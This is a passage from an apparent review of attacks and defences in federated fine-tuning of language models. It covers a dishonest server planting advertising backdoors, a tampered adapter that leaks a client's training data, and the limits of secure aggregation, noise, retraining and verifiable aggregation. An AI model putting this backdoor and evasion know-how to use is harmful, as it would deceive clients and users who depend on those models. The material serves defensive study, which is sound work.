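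Differences between the clients' data gave little protection. In one test, six clients trained on three different medical datasets, with two clients per dataset. Attack success rates ranged from 85 to 100 percent, and quality on ordinary questions never fell by more than about 0.2 points. The server adds the backdoor after averaging, so differences between clients cannot dilute it.

All the clients in each run used the same model. If clients used several architectures, a dishonest server would have to retrain one model for each architecture, but it could use the same poisoned examples for all of them. Nobody has tested this version of the attack.

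### A tampered adapter that leaks training data

A dishonest server can also use its control over the model to steal data. In *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tampered with an adapter before training so that a client's update would record the client's training examples. They call this a privacy backdoor. It has no trigger and does not make the model give wrong answers.

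In the main tests, ten clients held 800 examples each, and the server targeted one client. It recovered between 53 and 80 percent of that client's examples, depending on the model and dataset. The recovered text was nearly exact when clients used the simplest training algorithm. With AdamW, which is more common for language models, the server usually recovered the general meaning but got many words wrong. Uneven data across clients reduced recovery only slightly.

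Clients would have had little reason to suspect the attack, because in tests with GPT-2 it changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. In one case, accuracy was slightly higher with the attack.

The attack worked even though the server could see only the sum of the clients' updates. The server sent the target client a different adapter from the one it sent the others, which made the target's contribution stand out in the sum. Clients could detect this by comparing hashes of their adapters. In a federation with mixed ranks or architectures, some adapters differ legitimately, so clients could compare hashes only with others that should have the same adapter.

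Shi and colleagues recommend checking where adapters come from and screening them for odd patterns, such as repeated rows of weights. The attack needs a larger type of adapter than LoRA at the model's input, although the rest of the model can use LoRA. Clients that accept only ordinary LoRA adapters would therefore block this version of the attack.

### Hiding client updates from the server

Secure aggregation lets a server calculate the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single update. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If their updates are 3 and 5 and the random number is 7, they send 10 and −2, which the server adds to get 8.

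The advertising attack still succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time when Zhu and colleagues gave the server only the sums of clients' updates. The sum of a few clients' updates evidently leaks enough about the kind of data they hold for the attack to work.

Adding noise to the updates reduced the model's quality more than it reduced the attack's success. With full fine-tuning, the noise lowered quality from 7.69 to 3.69 before any poisoning, and the attack then succeeded every time. With LoRA, quality fell from 7.46 to 3.85, and the attack succeeded 95 percent of the time. The team used the most noise the model could tolerate without training becoming unstable, yet considered it too little for a practical privacy guarantee.

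Both defences limit what the server learns but not what it sends back. Even a server that learned nothing could attack with generic examples, an approach that succeeded 93 percent of the time. Better secrecy might make the attack easier to notice by forcing the attacker to use poison that visibly damages the model.

### Testing and retraining the delivered model

Clients can check for tampering by comparing the final model with the one from the previous round. In the medical test, an ordinary round changed the layers that Zhu and colleagues measured by 0.144 on average, while the poisoned update changed them by 0.419, or 2.9 times as much. In the mental-health test, the figures were 0.152 and 0.386, a ratio of about 2.5. An attacker who expected this check could make a smaller change or disguise it, and the team did not test the check against such an attacker.

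Comparing answers might be harder to evade. A client could ask the previous and new models the same questions, including requests for products, services and professionals, and look for names that only the new model recommends. The backdoor responds to many wordings, so the client would need to guess the topic but not the exact phrase. The client could also keep using the previous model, which would lack only one round of training. Nobody has tested either precaution, and a server that expected them could insert the backdoor earlier and renew it.

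Fine-tuning the delivered model on clean data has better evidence behind it. Zhu and colleagues did this with the fully fine-tuned LLaMA model on medical questions:

| Training steps by the client | Clean examples used | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 5 | 25 | 87% |
| 10 | 50 | 85% |
| 20 | 100 | 80% |
| 40 | 200 | 42% |
| 60 | 300 | 15% |
| 100 | 500 | 8% |

The backdoor survived 20 steps of extra training fairly well, then faded quickly. A client that stopped early would have gained little protection, but 500 examples were only a fifth of what each client held in the main experiments. After 100 steps, the model still advertised the clinic in about one in twelve answers to triggered questions. The paper does not report how the extra training affected quality.

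Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to the trigger's ordinary words, which clean training can affect more than it affects rare ones. Other backdoors may persist longer, such as the one Cui and colleagues designed to survive clean fine-tuning.

The test also covered only full fine-tuning. A client that uses LoRA should continue training the adapter it received, because that adapter contains the backdoor. If the client merges the adapter into the base weights and trains a new one, the backdoor becomes part of the frozen weights, and ordinary LoRA updates are often too weak to override it.

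### Proving that the server averaged correctly

Verifiable aggregation lets clients check the server's arithmetic. In *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025), each client signs its update with a private key. The server adds up the updates and combines the signatures. If three clients send 2, 3 and 4, the combined signature is valid only for a total of 9. A server that returned 10 would fail the check, and so would one that retrained the model after averaging. The method also uses secure aggregation to hide individual updates.

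For one million parameters, signing took each client 2.8 seconds and checking took about 10 milliseconds. If signing time grows in proportion to size, signing all eight billion parameters of a model like LLaMA-3.1-8B would take over six hours per round. LoRA makes signing much more practical, because rank-8 adapters on the four attention matrices in each layer of LLaMA-2-7B have about 8.4 million parameters, which would take about 23 seconds to sign.

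Mixed ranks could remove much of that advantage, because the server then has to average the products BA, which are as large as the original weight matrices. For the same layers of LLaMA-2-7B, each client would have to sign about 2.1 billion numbers, taking about 100 minutes per round. Each client would also have to reduce the verified average to its own rank, or check that the server did this correctly.

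The signatures work on whole numbers, so clients must round their updates. Rounding to four decimal places preserved accuracy in tests on small image models, but rounding to two cut accuracy on CIFAR from 79 to 10 percent. Language models may need more precision. At a learning rate of 0.00001, AdamW typically changes a weight by about that much per step, so most changes after four steps would round to zero at four decimal places. Eight decimal places, which was also tested, would preserve them.

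A correct sum can still include a poisoned update from a dishonest client. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the filtering of updates verifiable too. Each client publishes a commitment, a code that fixes its update without revealing it. The server discards updates that point in a different direction from the rest, averages the others, and publishes a proof that it followed this rule for every committed update. Anyone can check the proof, but the server still sees the updates.

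The rule has to be simple because proving that sorting or clustering was done correctly takes a lot of computation. Across three datasets and six attacks, the rule lost 2.7 points of accuracy on average, compared with 1.8 for the team's earlier method, which clients cannot verify. Servers could produce the proofs within minutes for the small classifiers in these tests. None of the attacks was a backdoor. A proof that the server followed the rule also does not show that the rule removed the right clients. When honest clients' data differ widely, the server could follow the rule and still discard honest updates while keeping a malicious one.

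Special hardware could help verify more complicated procedures, such as distillation between different architectures. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and issue a signed report identifying its code. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) combines these reports with checks by randomly chosen clients, so that a dishonest server cannot rely on accomplices to approve a false report. The checks add a small, constant overhead for each client. The system is meant to guarantee that the server adds the promised privacy noise, but similar reports could show which program produced the final model.

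None of these methods protects against poisoned inputs. A server could prove that it had averaged every update correctly even though the base model contained a backdoor, or it could run an approved distillation program on a poisoned public dataset. The tampered adapter from Shi and colleagues would also pass a check of the averaging, because the server tampers with it before training and can then average the updates honestly.

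Clients also have to make sure they use the model they verified. If the server's operator runs the finished model for them, it can change the system prompt or the documents supplied to the model without changing the weights. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such methods may be simpler than their own attack. A client can prevent this by running the verified weights on its own machines, with a prompt and documents it controls.
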